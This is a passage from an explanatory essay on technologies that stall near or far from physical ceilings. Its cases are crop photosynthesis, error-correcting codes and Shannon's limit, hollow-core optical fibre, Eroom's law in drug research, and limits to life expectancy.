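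Closeness to the ceiling does not seem to explain why farm wheat yields stalled, because potential yield kept rising afterward. If closeness had been holding farm yields back, they should have risen with the potential. A headroom of 1.3 might still suggest that farms were near their ceiling, since fine-tuning a crop gets expensive well before it reaches its full potential, and wheat may not earn enough to justify the expense.

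The Dutch conclusion has two weak points. Silva and colleagues estimated the role of management by subtraction, so any error in their estimates for breeding or climate also changes their estimate for management. Their crop model also cannot simulate extreme weather. This matters less in the Netherlands, where drought is rarely severe, than in France, and may partly explain why the two studies disagree about the climate. Breeding may not keep raising yields either, since a recent study reported a possible ceiling in the genetic potential of German wheat.

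### Attempts to improve photosynthesis

For a long time, researchers had little interest in improving photosynthesis, because crops with faster photosynthesis did not reliably yield more. Many thought yield depended on how much carbohydrate the seeds could absorb. The Illinois soybean experiment gave some evidence against this. Researchers released carbon dioxide over some plots, raising the concentration from 380 to 550 parts per million. Leaf photosynthesis rose by about 23% and yield by 15%. Extra photosynthesis can therefore increase yield, though by a smaller percentage.

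Plant scientists have since tried to get the same effect through genetic engineering. In *Synthetic glycolate metabolism pathways stimulate crop growth and productivity in the field*, South, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019) gave tobacco a less energy-intensive way to recycle the toxic product of photorespiration. The best of the three designs they tested combined a gene from a green alga, a gene from pumpkin, and a change that partly blocked the plant's natural pathway. In replicated field trials, these plants produced 20% more biomass than ordinary tobacco in 2016 and 24% more in 2017.

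Those large gains were in leaves and stems, and a grain crop would still have to turn them into seed. In rice, a different shortcut raised photosynthesis by 22%, but *Climate change challenges, plant science solutions* reports that the effect on yield varied from season to season. Field trials of such shortcuts now include potatoes, according to *Photosynthetic Responses to Rising CO2 and Temperature*, a review published in August 2026.

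A second approach concerns how leaves protect themselves from bright sun. A leaf avoids damage by turning surplus energy into heat. When a cloud or another leaf shades it, this protection takes minutes to switch off, and meanwhile the leaf wastes light it could use. In models, this delay reduces soybeans' daily carbon uptake by about 11%.

In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois reported soybeans with three added genes that made photoprotection relax faster. Seed production rose by an average of 24.5% in one of two years. *Advances in light system engineering across the phototrophic spectrum* notes that five of the eight modified lines yielded more in the first season.

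In *Evaluating the Combined Effects of Elevated CO2 and Accelerated NPQ Relaxation*, Singh, De Souza and colleagues (2026) retested one of the lines, chosen because it had yielded well before. They grew it beside ordinary soybeans in four blocks during the 2021 season, both in normal air and with extra carbon dioxide. Young plants used light more efficiently but took in no more carbon, and seed yield did not increase in either condition. A trial of one line in one season cannot rule out a modest benefit. But similar changes had reduced growth or yield in potatoes, creeping bentgrass and the research plant Arabidopsis, so the first soybean result looks unlikely to hold generally.

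Some plant scientists had already warned against such claims. Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Scale up trials to validate modified crops' benefits*, discuss papers, including the 2022 soybean study, that reported increases of 10% to 68% from changing one or a few genes. They argue that hardly any of these findings have led to higher yields on farms. Many of the trials took place in greenhouses or on small plots, and some researchers reported only their best plots. The critics ask for:

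- standard measures of yield
- repeated trials across places and years
- farm-like conditions with modern varieties
- proper controls
- a focus on genes that breeders might have missed

Breeders regard a yield gain of 1–5% as a breakthrough. The seed company Corteva tested 1,671 genes in maize over two decades. Only 22 did well enough in a first trial to justify more work, and only one met the company's hopes in later rounds. Trials of that gene in 48 hybrids, across 58 combinations of place and year, showed a yield increase of about 2%. Doubling yields would take 35 such gains, assuming they compounded fully.

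The critics think that few genes with large benefits remain, because intense selection has already put the good variants into commercial crops. This argument is strong for genes that breeders could have selected, but weaker for the tobacco pathway, which uses genes from an alga and a pumpkin that were never available to tobacco breeders.

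## Communication links: a proven limit and a limit of glass

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how fast a noisy link can carry data without errors, however the data is encoded. Engineers have come within 1% of this limit, at least in simulations, whereas food crops convert sunlight at no more than about half of their theoretical maximum. A second limit in communications is how transparent glass can be. Glass fibres stayed close to that limit for about forty years, until engineers passed it by sending the light through air.

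### Shannon's limit

Every receiver picks up noise along with the signal. A sender can protect a message by adding redundancy, for example by sending each bit three times and letting the receiver take the majority, but this cuts the data rate to a third. It seemed natural that a sender who wanted almost no errors would have to accept an extremely slow link. Shannon proved otherwise. At any rate below a link's capacity, a good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes, and above capacity no code can. For the most common model of noise, the formula is

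capacity = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies the link uses. S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second.

A geometric argument shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the sender transmits a long series of n numbers, which we can treat as one point in n-dimensional space. Noise moves the point by a distance that is almost always close to √(nN). Each message therefore needs a ball of that radius to itself, or the receiver will confuse it with another. All the received points lie within a bigger ball of radius √(n(S + N)). Volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so the number of small balls that fit inside the big one is at most about

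((S + N)/N)^(n/2)

The base-2 logarithm of this number is the number of bits the series can carry, (n/2) × log₂(1 + S/N). A link of bandwidth W can carry 2W numbers per second, which gives Shannon's formula. The argument holds however the sender arranges the points, so it applies to every code, including codes nobody has invented yet.

Engineers measure how far a code is from the limit in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 3 dB is about a factor of 2. To send η bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, a link needs an S/N of at least 2^η − 1. The gap is then

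gap in dB = 10 × log₁₀(S/N used ÷ S/N needed at minimum)

At 2 bits per second per hertz, the minimum signal-to-noise ratio is 3. A link with no coding needs a ratio of about 18 to keep errors to one bit in 100,000, according to *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by Costello and Forney (2006). This gap of 7.8 dB means the link uses six times as much power as it would with a code that reached the limit.

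### The "coding is dead" workshop

In the 1950s and 1960s, most coding theorists used algebra to design sets of messages that differed from each other in as many digits as possible, so that a receiver could correct a few wrong digits. The early codes saved little power. Costello and Forney give savings of 0.9 to 2.3 dB for three of them. One reason was that receivers first rounded each incoming signal to 0 or 1, which discarded information about how clear the signal was and raised the power needed by 2–3 dB.

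At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon told his colleagues that they were a small, inbred group who had lost touch with reality, and showed a slide of rats crowded into a pen. Engineers still remember this as the "coding is dead" talk. No written record of it seems to survive, and the story rests on a column that Bob Lucky, a participant, wrote about twenty years later, so it is hard to know how many people in the room agreed.

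Shannon's formula gave them a reason not to. Around that time Linkabit, a company co-founded by Irwin Jacobs, built a decoder for a code that saved about 6 dB. No code could save more than 11.2 dB, even on a link with unlimited bandwidth, so about 5 dB remained, or a factor of three in power. At the workshop, Jacobs held up a chip and said that it was the future of coding.

A pessimist still had a reasonable case in 1971. *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015) explains that Shannon had proved that good codes exist without showing how to build one. He had shown that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly be good, but the obvious way to decode it is to compare the received signal with every possible message, which takes about 10³⁰¹ comparisons for a message of 1,000 bits. Theorists had also proved that sequential decoding, a popular shortcut, could not work above a certain "cutoff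 rate", which is lower than capacity. This was a conditional ceiling because it applied to one decoding method, but nobody yet had a practical method that avoided it.

Costello and Forney think Weldon was right about algebraic coding, which had reached diminishing returns. Other kinds of code replaced it. By 2006 electronics had also become about a million times faster, so engineers could run decoders that would have been hopeless in 1971.

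### Turbo codes and the remaining gap

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of check bits, one computed from the data in their original order and the other from the data in a scrambled order. The receiver has a simple decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes on only the information it has added. The second uses this to improve its own estimates, and the two keep exchanging information until the estimates settle.

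The code came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit, and decoding it took about as much work as decoding the code NASA had used since the 1970s. Many experts assumed the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

Researchers then rediscovered low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s. Each check in such a code covers only a few of the bits, so a decoder can again work by passing probabilities back and forth. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that would come within 0.0045 dB of the limit if its blocks were infinitely long. In their simulations, a similar code with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.04 dB.

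| Code | Gap to the Shannon limit | Power used, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Chung and colleagues, simulated, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.009 times |
| Chung and colleagues, in theory, 2001 | 0.0045 dB | 1.001 times |

In 2006 Costello and Forney asked again whether coding theory was dead. They answered that little performance was left to gain on ordinary noisy links, though researchers could still simplify decoders and work on harder problems such as networks with many users. This time the small remaining gap supported their answer. Engineers routinely came within 1 dB of the limit, and no future invention could save more than that remaining fraction of a decibel.

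The known limit was therefore useful for forecasting how much codes could still improve, but of little use for forecasting when they would. Before turbo codes, the best codes were more than 1.5 dB from the limit. In 1993, turbo codes alone closed over half of that gap, which would have surprised a forecaster who expected progress to slow smoothly near the ceiling.

### Better channels

Shannon's limit applies to a link with a given bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio, and engineers can change both. In 1994 they agreed on what some called the "ultimate modem standard", which sent up to 28,800 bits per second over a telephone line, later raised to 33,600. In 1998 a new standard let users send data directly over the digital lines inside the telephone network, which carried 56,000 or 64,000 bits per second. The new modems were faster because they used a better channel, and they did not exceed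 Shannon's limit.

Extra bandwidth usually helps more than extra power. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, while doubling the signal power adds at most one bit per second per hertz. Warwick (2026), in *UK university lab hails ‘first major development in optical fibre technology’*, reports a rate of 450 terabits per second through ordinary fibre already in the ground, using 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth. Long-distance links typically use about 10 terahertz.

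Glass also limits how much power is useful. Strong light slightly changes the glass it travels through, which distorts the signal. In a typical long-distance fibre, more than one or two milliwatts per channel makes reception worse.

### The limit of glass

A fibre loses a fixed share of its light with every kilometre. The best glass fibres lose 0.14 dB per kilometre, or about 3%, so after 100 kilometres only 4% of the light is left.

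Most of this loss comes from Rayleigh scattering. Makers draw fibres from hot, very pure silica glass, and as it cools, tiny random variations in its density freeze into place. These variations are much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and each deflects a little light out of the fibre. The scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so light with twice the wavelength scatters a sixteenth as much. Engineers therefore use infrared light, but they cannot keep moving to longer wavelengths because silica begins to absorb the light. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, put the best compromise at 1,550–1,580 nm, where the loss is about 0.14 dB per kilometre.

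Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues report in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* that the lowest loss in glass fibre was 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1985 and 0.1396 in 2024. That is a 9% improvement in 39 years. Despite extensive research, nobody made a glass more transparent than silica. This looks like a true stall at a physical limit. The only reservation is that the usual figure for the limit, 0.14, is also the current record. The strength of the scattering depends on how the glass cooled, so the limit is less exact than Shannon's, and the figure partly reflects what fibre makers have achieved so far.

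Communication links kept improving during the stall. Operators installed amplifiers, which a long link needs every few dozen kilometres, and sent more wavelengths through each fibre.

### Hollow-core fibre

In 2025, Petrovich and colleagues reported in Nature Photonics a new fibre that loses 0.091 dB per kilometre, 35% less than the best glass-core fibre. After 100 kilometres, 12% of the light is left, three times as much as in glass-core fibre.

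The light travels through a channel of air about 29 micrometres wide. Five sets of nested glass tubes surround the channel, with walls only 500 nm thick. An ordinary fibre keeps light in because its core has a higher refractive index than the glass around it, and air cannot do that. The thin walls act as mirrors instead. Light passes through a wall easily only near the wavelengths

2t × √(n² − 1)/m

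where t is the thickness of the wall, n is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.45) and m is any whole number. For a 500 nm wall, the longest of these wavelengths is about 1,050 nm. At 1,550 nm the walls reflect nearly all the light back into the channel. Well over 99% of the light's power then travels in air, so the density variations in the glass hardly affect it. Some light still leaks out through the walls, scatters off their slightly rough surfaces or escapes where the fibre has tiny bends.

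Losses this small are hard to measure. The team's first fibre was only 4 kilometres long, and different methods gave values from 0.055 to 0.11 dB per kilometre. They then made a 15-kilometre fibre. Four tests comparing the light coming out of the whole fibre with that from a short piece of it averaged 0.091 dB per kilometre, and a separate method based on reflected light gave 0.095. Most of the team worked for Microsoft, which is installing this kind of fibre, but the agreement between the two methods makes the result fairly convincing.

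Hollow-core fibre improved quickly while glass-core fibre barely changed. Loss in hollow-core fibre fell from 0.65 dB per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022, and *First Triple Nested Antiresonant Nodeless Hollow Core Fiber* (2025) reports a total fall of more than 100-fold in a decade. According to *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026), the Chinese manufacturer YOFC reported 0.040 dB per kilometre in 2026.

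### Deployment in 2026

Microsoft has more than 1,200 kilometres of hollow-core fibre carrying live traffic, and it planned to have 15,000 kilometres by late 2026. Amazon's cloud division was using the fibre at roughly five to ten sites early in the year. Both companies mainly want shorter delays. Finance.ua's *Китай випробував новий тип оптоволокна* reports that China Telecom and YOFC sent 51.3 terabits per second over about 206 kilometres without a repeater in a field trial on a commercial cable.

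The fibre in these networks has a higher loss than the record fibre. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* (2026) gives a loss of 0.091 dB per kilometre for 1,200 kilometres of Microsoft's fibre, but Petrovich and colleagues measured that figure on 15 kilometres. Saber and Jiang put the loss of production fibre at 0.10–0.15 dB per kilometre, which is about the same as the best glass and better than the 0.20 of ordinary installed fibre.

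Hollow-core fibre is also expensive and sensitive to bending. An engineer at the test equipment maker EXFO explains in *Hollow core fiber's big test* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) that if installers leave an end open, the fibre sucks in gases such as carbon dioxide, which absorb some wavelengths. Kendall (2026) reports in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* that analysts at CRU Group think large-scale adoption is years away. But operators may not need to replace all their existing fibre. Tornatore (2026) calculates in *When Less is More* that using hollow-core fibre for 6–24% of a network's total length could let an operator run up to half as many small local data centres.

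### What a bypass can change

The derivation of a limit shows what kind of bypass is possible. Shannon's argument covers every code, so no new code can exceed his limit on the same channel. The argument from Rayleigh scattering assumes that light travels through glass, so it doesn't apply when light travels through something else, as it does in hollow-core fibre. Such fibre can raise a link's capacity because more of the signal arrives, but Shannon's formula still limits any code used on it. Tripling the light that arrives, with the same noise, adds at most about 1.6 bits per second per hertz.

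Engineers knew about this way round the limit of glass long before they could use it. In the mid-twentieth century Bell Labs sent high-frequency radio waves through hollow metal pipes, with losses as low as 0.5 dB per kilometre. It gave up the project in the mid-1970s because the pipes were hard to install and uneconomical. A forecaster in 1985 could therefore have predicted that glass would stall and that hollow fibre might get past its limit, but not when. Fibre makers needed four decades to get round the limit of glass, compared with the three years or so that chip makers needed for silicon dioxide.

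Hollow-core fibre also has limits. Petrovich and colleagues calculate that widening the channel to 50 micrometres could reduce the loss to 0.018 dB per kilometre, a headroom of about a factor of 2.2 from YOFC's 0.040. The wider fibre would lose light in any bend with a radius below 16 centimetres, compared with about 4 centimetres for the 2025 fibre. These figures come from a model that the team fitted to its own fibres, so a different design might do better.

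Signal speed has a firmer limit, the speed of light in a vacuum. Hollow-core fibre has almost reached it, because light in the fibre's air channel travels only about 0.3% slower. Traders who want even shorter delays between two cities will need a straighter route.

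## Slowdowns without an evident ceiling: drug discovery and life expectancy

Telecom engineers could compare every new code with the limit given by Shannon's formula, but nobody has derived a maximum for how many drugs a billion dollars of research can produce or how long people can live on average. Even so, drug research became about a hundred times less productive between 1950 and 2010, and life expectancy in the longest-lived countries now rises more slowly than it used to.

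### Eroom's law

In 2012 the stock analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

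Scannell later explained in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA kept approving 20–30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but companies spent more and more on each one. On one of Foster's charts of performance against effort, drug discovery would have looked like a technology very close to its limit.

The measure is crude because it counts a cure and a slightly better painkiller equally. But drug companies' profits have also fallen relative to their research spending, from about twice that spending in the early 1960s to less than it now.

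Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes:

- *Better than the Beatles*: a new drug has to beat all the old ones, most of which are now cheap.
- *The cautious regulator*: each drug scandal since thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, has led to stricter rules, which rarely loosen again.
- *Throw money at it*: companies responded to problems by adding staff and budget, because research had always paid off before.
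- *Brute-force bias*: researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's chances in patients.

None of these is a physical limit. Society could accept more risk, though few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors often treated patients as experimental material. Companies could spend less. The Beatles problem concerns what a new drug is worth, so it would exist even if new drugs were as easy to find as ever. Generic drugs, which typically cost about a tenth as much as the branded versions, filled a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and fill over 90% today. Competition from generics pushes companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where their methods have worked badly.

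The fourth cause helps to explain why research became less productive while its tools became far better. DNA sequencing, for example, became cheaper even faster than computer chips did. Suppose a company tests n compounds in mice and takes the best one to patients. If the results follow bell curves, the benefit it can expect is

expected benefit = ρ × m(n)

where ρ is the correlation between results in mice and in people, and m(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 100 compounds m is 2.5, and for 10,000 it is only 3.9. If ρ is 0.2, testing a hundred times as many compounds raises the expected benefit from 0.50 to 0.77. A better mouse model, with a ρ of 0.31, would achieve the same with the original 100. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), which Scannell co-wrote, likewise stresses how much a change of 0.1 in this correlation matters.

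Good models also tend to fall out of commercial use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection predicted human results well, so companies used them to find antibiotics, nearly all of them before 1970. Those antibiotics then became cheap generics, so the models lost their commercial value and companies were left with the diseases for which models are poor.

The industry used up its best opportunities, which one could call a limit, but researchers can build better models. The number of possible compounds is practically infinite, and many of the molecules in the body that a drug might act on remain unexploited. Some diseases may turn out to be untreatable with drugs, but nobody can say which. *When Quality Beats Quantity* also objects to the common explanation that companies have picked the low-hanging fruit. People who say this usually infer from the fall in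 productivity that the remaining drugs are harder to find, but that fall is what they are trying to explain.

### Drug approvals since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, just before Scannell and colleagues published their law. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel and colleagues used the same measure and found a modest rise in drugs per billion dollars. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, describe the result more cautiously, as a decade in which costs stabilised.

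Genetics explains part of the change. Companies can now identify patients whose illness has the same genetic cause, often a rare single-gene disease, and can build models of such diseases that predict human results fairly well. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from an investor's newsletter called The Century of Biology, estimates that drugs supported by genetic evidence have two to three times the usual chance of success. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, as Ringel and colleagues also found. So although research produces more drugs, it may help patients no more per dollar than before.

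The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to the research contractor Charles River. That is about twice the old rate, but spending has grown too. In Lubroth's interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. The Century of Biology cites him for the claim that the decline has steadily continued, but his own account seems the better guide to his view. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 compiled public data up to 2024, which show about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars in 2012–2015 and a small rise since.

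Other measures look worse. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It concluded that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive", largely because so many drugs still fail in late trials. According to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Returns on research reached 7.0%, but were only 2.9% excluding GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss.

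Even Deloitte's figures show a break from the old trend. If productivity had kept halving every nine years, the inflation-adjusted cost of a drug would have more than tripled in those 15 years. Deloitte's figure rose by a factor of 2.2, or about 1.5 if part of the increase is inflation.

Extrapolating the decline in 2010 would therefore have been much too pessimistic. Someone who expected a recovery because no law of nature prevented one would also have forecast poorly, since a dollar of research still yields roughly a hundredth as many drugs as in 1950. Earlier judgements were no more reliable. In 1982 a writer in *Nature* speculated about the end of the search for new drugs, and in 1997 others celebrated progress against AIDS as the return of a golden age, 13 years before the decline stopped.

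A forecaster would have learned more by asking which costs could fall. The Century of Biology quotes an estimate that work before human trials makes up about 7% of a drug's out-of-pocket development cost. Making that work free would save little unless the resulting drugs also failed less often. The newsletter expresses hope that AI will produce such drugs. Scannell expects modest effects in the near term, because an AI system trained on data from poor disease models will mostly produce wrong answers faster.

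### Broken limits to life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die if they faced this year's death rates throughout their lives. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest national figure had risen by three months per year for 160 years, from about 45 for Swedish women in 1840 to almost 85 for Japanese women.

Experts had repeatedly announced that this rise was nearly over. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years from the lowest death rates he thought possible at each age, given the medical knowledge of the time. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* notes that New Zealand had already passed 65. On average, the published maxima it plots lasted five years before some country exceeded them.

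Dublin's figure was a ceiling only for the medicine he could imagine. He also relied on data from the United States, which was not the healthiest country even then.

*Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* describes another method, which plots the average expected age at death for newborns on one line and for people who have reached 65 on another. In the United States, the first line rose from 49 in 1900 to 78 in 2007, and the second from about 77 to 84. The lines would meet if nobody died before 65, and they cannot cross. If both are extended straight, they meet at age 85 in about 2035. The physician James Fries got the same age with this method in 1980, but Japanese women's life expectancy at birth passed 85 in 2002.

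The geometry is correct, but the lines can keep rising together after they meet, as long as people over 65 live longer, so the meeting point is not a maximum. Its position also depends on which years the analyst extends, and data that start later give a later and higher meeting point. This ceiling was fitted to data, and like many other fitted ceilings it was too low.

Both methods assumed that medicine could do little about deaths in old age. *The Remarkable Improvements in Survival at Older Ages* (Vaupel, 1997) quotes the gerontologist Leonard Hayflick as saying that "nothing can be done about old age". But death rates among people over 80 had been falling for decades.

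Oeppen and Vaupel also explained why the rise so often seemed to be ending. A country that catches up with the leaders gains years quickly and then slows to their pace, while a leader that falls behind also slows. In both cases, the country's chart levels off even though the record keeps rising. Catching up can also slow progress worldwide. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* that gains in 166 countries fell from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010. Even the lower figure exceeds the record's rise of three months a year.

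### Slower gains since 1990

Record life expectancy is useful for showing that a proposed maximum is wrong, but its steady rise in the past does not guarantee that the rise will continue. Other demographers have since found that the record rose at different rates in different periods, and that some of the early data were doubtful.

The rise in record life expectancy for women seems to have slowed since 2002, although *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2021) said that the rise of almost 2.5 years per decade had continued to the present. In Japan's official life tables, women's life expectancy rose from 85.23 years in 2002 to 87.45 in 2019, or about 1.3 years per decade. Women in Hong Kong had reached about 88 by then, but even with that figure the record rose by only about 1.7 years per decade.

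S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024) that, overall, life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990. They used national death statistics from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Deaths had become more concentrated in a narrow range of old ages, and further gains had become harder to achieve. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Some demographers had predicted that most children born since 2000 in such countries would live that long.

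Part of this slowdown follows from arithmetic. If 10% of children die before age five and the rest live to 70 on average, preventing all those early deaths adds about seven years to life expectancy. If only 0.4% of children die and the rest live to 85, preventing those deaths adds about four months. A death rate cannot fall below zero, so this source of gains has a ceiling, and rich countries have almost reached it.

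Reductions in old-age death rates have no such ceiling in sight. Adult death rates roughly double with every seven or eight years of age, so cutting them by 10% at every age delays death by about a year. Adding 2.5 years to life expectancy per decade would require cutting adult death rates by about a fifth every decade. That is demanding, but the required percentage cut does not grow as people live longer. Whether such cuts can continue depends on biology and medicine. Olshansky told TIME that the public-health measures and treatments behind the twentieth century's gains are approaching their full effect.

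Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, found a slowdown using a different measure, cohort life expectancy, which is the average lifespan of people born in the same year. Many people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the study used several methods to forecast their future death rates. In rich countries, life expectancy is likely to rise substantially more slowly across these generations than it did across earlier ones.

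More than half of that slowdown comes from trends in deaths under age five. Those trends are already known, because even people born in 2000 turned five more than twenty years ago. Andrade and colleagues therefore think a reversal is unlikely even if their forecasts for older ages are too pessimistic. Their finding supports Olshansky's conclusion about the pace, but mostly because rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. It is only weak evidence of a limit to how long adults can live.

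### Is there a biological ceiling?

Olshansky and colleagues did not derive a maximum lifespan from biology. Their percentages for survival to 100 hold only if ageing continues at its present speed. The optimists' forecasts are not derived from biology either. They extrapolate from a long period in which life expectancy rose linearly.

The longest life on record is 122 years, and the maximum age people reach has not risen along with the average. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), says the same of the years Olshansky studied. The record is only an observation, but *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* describes a proposed limit of 120–150 years, the age at which blood markers of ageing would reach levels the body could not survive. This limit is also an extrapolation, because nobody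 has measured those markers in a person aged 130.

Even if the limit on human lifespan is 120–150 years, that is 1.4 to 1.7 times the life expectancy of Japanese women. Average lifespan could approach the limit only if nearly everyone died at about the same very old age. The limit is too far away to explain why gains slowed after 1990.

Olshansky's critics mostly dispute whether the past is a good guide. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine has so far treated the diseases of old age one at a time, and that treating ageing itself is a new approach that past trends cannot reflect. Blagosklonny (2021), *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin extend maximum lifespan in animals. This is a reasonable argument against a fixed limit, but it is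 not evidence that such treatments will work in people. Fight Aging! concedes that none is in widespread clinical use. The advocates are hoping for a bypass, in the sense used for engines and aircraft, and Olshansky's own conclusion allows for one.

For most of the twentieth century, the best forecast was to extend the record line. Dublin's maximum was more than 20 years too low. Extending the line from 2002 would have given 89.5 years for 2019, which was one or two years too high. That is a small error in the level of life expectancy but a large one in its rate of increase, since Japanese women gained only about half as many years as the line implied. Nobody knew of a nearby ceiling on adult lifespan in 2002, and nobody knows of one now. The lack of a known ceiling was a good reason to distrust anyone who announced a maximum, but it didn't guarantee that the old pace would last or that it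 will return.

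## What the historical cases show together

Glass fibre stopped improving very close to its physical ceiling, but drug discovery and life expectancy slowed with no known ceiling nearby. The table compares all the cases. "Share reached" is the performance at the stall divided by the ceiling. Where a lower number is better, it is the ceiling divided by the performance at the stall.

| Case and measure | Ceiling | Who stated it, and when | Share reached | What stopped progress | What followed |
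|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steam plants, efficiency | Carnot bound, 66% at 621 °C | Carnot, 1824 (formula later) | 61% | Failing boiler tubes, cost of breakdowns | Slightly better plants abroad; combined cycle at 62–64% |
| Piston aircraft, top speed | Speed of sound, which propeller tips reach first | Aerodynamicists, by about 1930 | 62% | Shock waves on propellers, drag, less funding | Jets, at 3,530 km/h by 1976 |
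| Airliners, cruising speed | None nearby, but drag climbs steeply near Mach 1 | Aerodynamicists, by the 1950s | – | Fuel cost, ban on sonic booms | Concorde, retired in 2003 |
| Gate oxide, thickness | 1.2 nm in practice | Bell Labs, 1999 | 100% | Electrons tunnelling through | Hafnium-based insulators from 2007 |
| Processors, clock speed | None on speed itself; 60 millivolts per tenfold cut in leakage | Dennard warned about leakage in 1974 | – | Heat | Several processors per chip |
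| Optical lithography, smallest feature | 1,440 nm | Industry experts, 1977 | Passed | No stall at this limit | 40 nm by about 2007 |
| European wheat, yield | 4.6% of sunlight converted | Zhu, Long and Ort, 2008 | About 43% | Disputed: farm management, heat, drought | No clear recovery |
| Error-correcting codes, power needed | Shannon limit | Shannon, 1948 | 56% in the 1970s | No practical decoder for better codes | Turbo codes, at 85% in 1993 |
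| Glass fibre, light lost | About 0.14 dB per kilometre | Fibre physicists, partly from the record itself | 91% in 1985 | Scattering in the glass | Hollow-core fibre, at 0.091 dB in 2025 |
| Drugs approved per billion dollars | None known | Nobody | – | Stricter rules, cheap older drugs, poor disease models | Roughly flat since 2010 |
| Life expectancy, leading countries | None derived; one estimate was 64.75 years | Dublin, 1928 | Passed | Few child deaths left to prevent | Slower gains |

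The percentages are only roughly comparable because they depend on which limit is used. Steam plants had reached a little over 70% of their limit if it is set by the steam cycle instead of Carnot's bound. The gate oxide was at its practical minimum thickness, but a perfectly smooth layer could have been 0.7 nm thick, which would make the share 58%. The wheat figure is for C3 crops in good conditions generally, while farms in one Dutch region had reached about 75% of the potential yield calculated for that region with a crop model.

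### Stalls far from the ceiling

Several of these technologies stalled well below any fundamental ceiling because they hit a lower limit first, such as the strength of boiler tubes or the amount of heat a desktop fan can remove.

A fundamental ceiling therefore gives only an upper bound on future improvement. A headroom of 1.7 rules out a doubling but is compatible with any improvement up to a factor of 1.7, including none. Airliners have a headroom of a million against the speed of light, so that ceiling doesn't rule out any realistic forecast of their speed.

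Outside these cases too, it is common for a technology to have large headroom and still not improve. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, sort technologies into a small group whose costs fall roughly exponentially and a large majority whose costs, after inflation, hardly change. Carbon capture has been used commercially in oil recovery for 50 years without getting cheaper. Nuclear power has become more expensive, though no physical law prevents reactors from costing much less than they do now.

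Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, despite enormous progress in finding and extracting them, because companies used up the accessible deposits first. Scannell describes a similar pattern in antibiotics, where the tools improved while the opportunities got worse. A forecaster who looked only for a physical ceiling would miss this kind of stall.

### Minimum energy for materials

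Small headroom was a more informative sign of a stall when someone had derived the ceiling independently of the trend, as with the gate oxide and, by 2006, error-correcting codes. Heavy industry provides further cases, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for making many materials. Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and separating them takes at least about 7 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of iron in any furnace.

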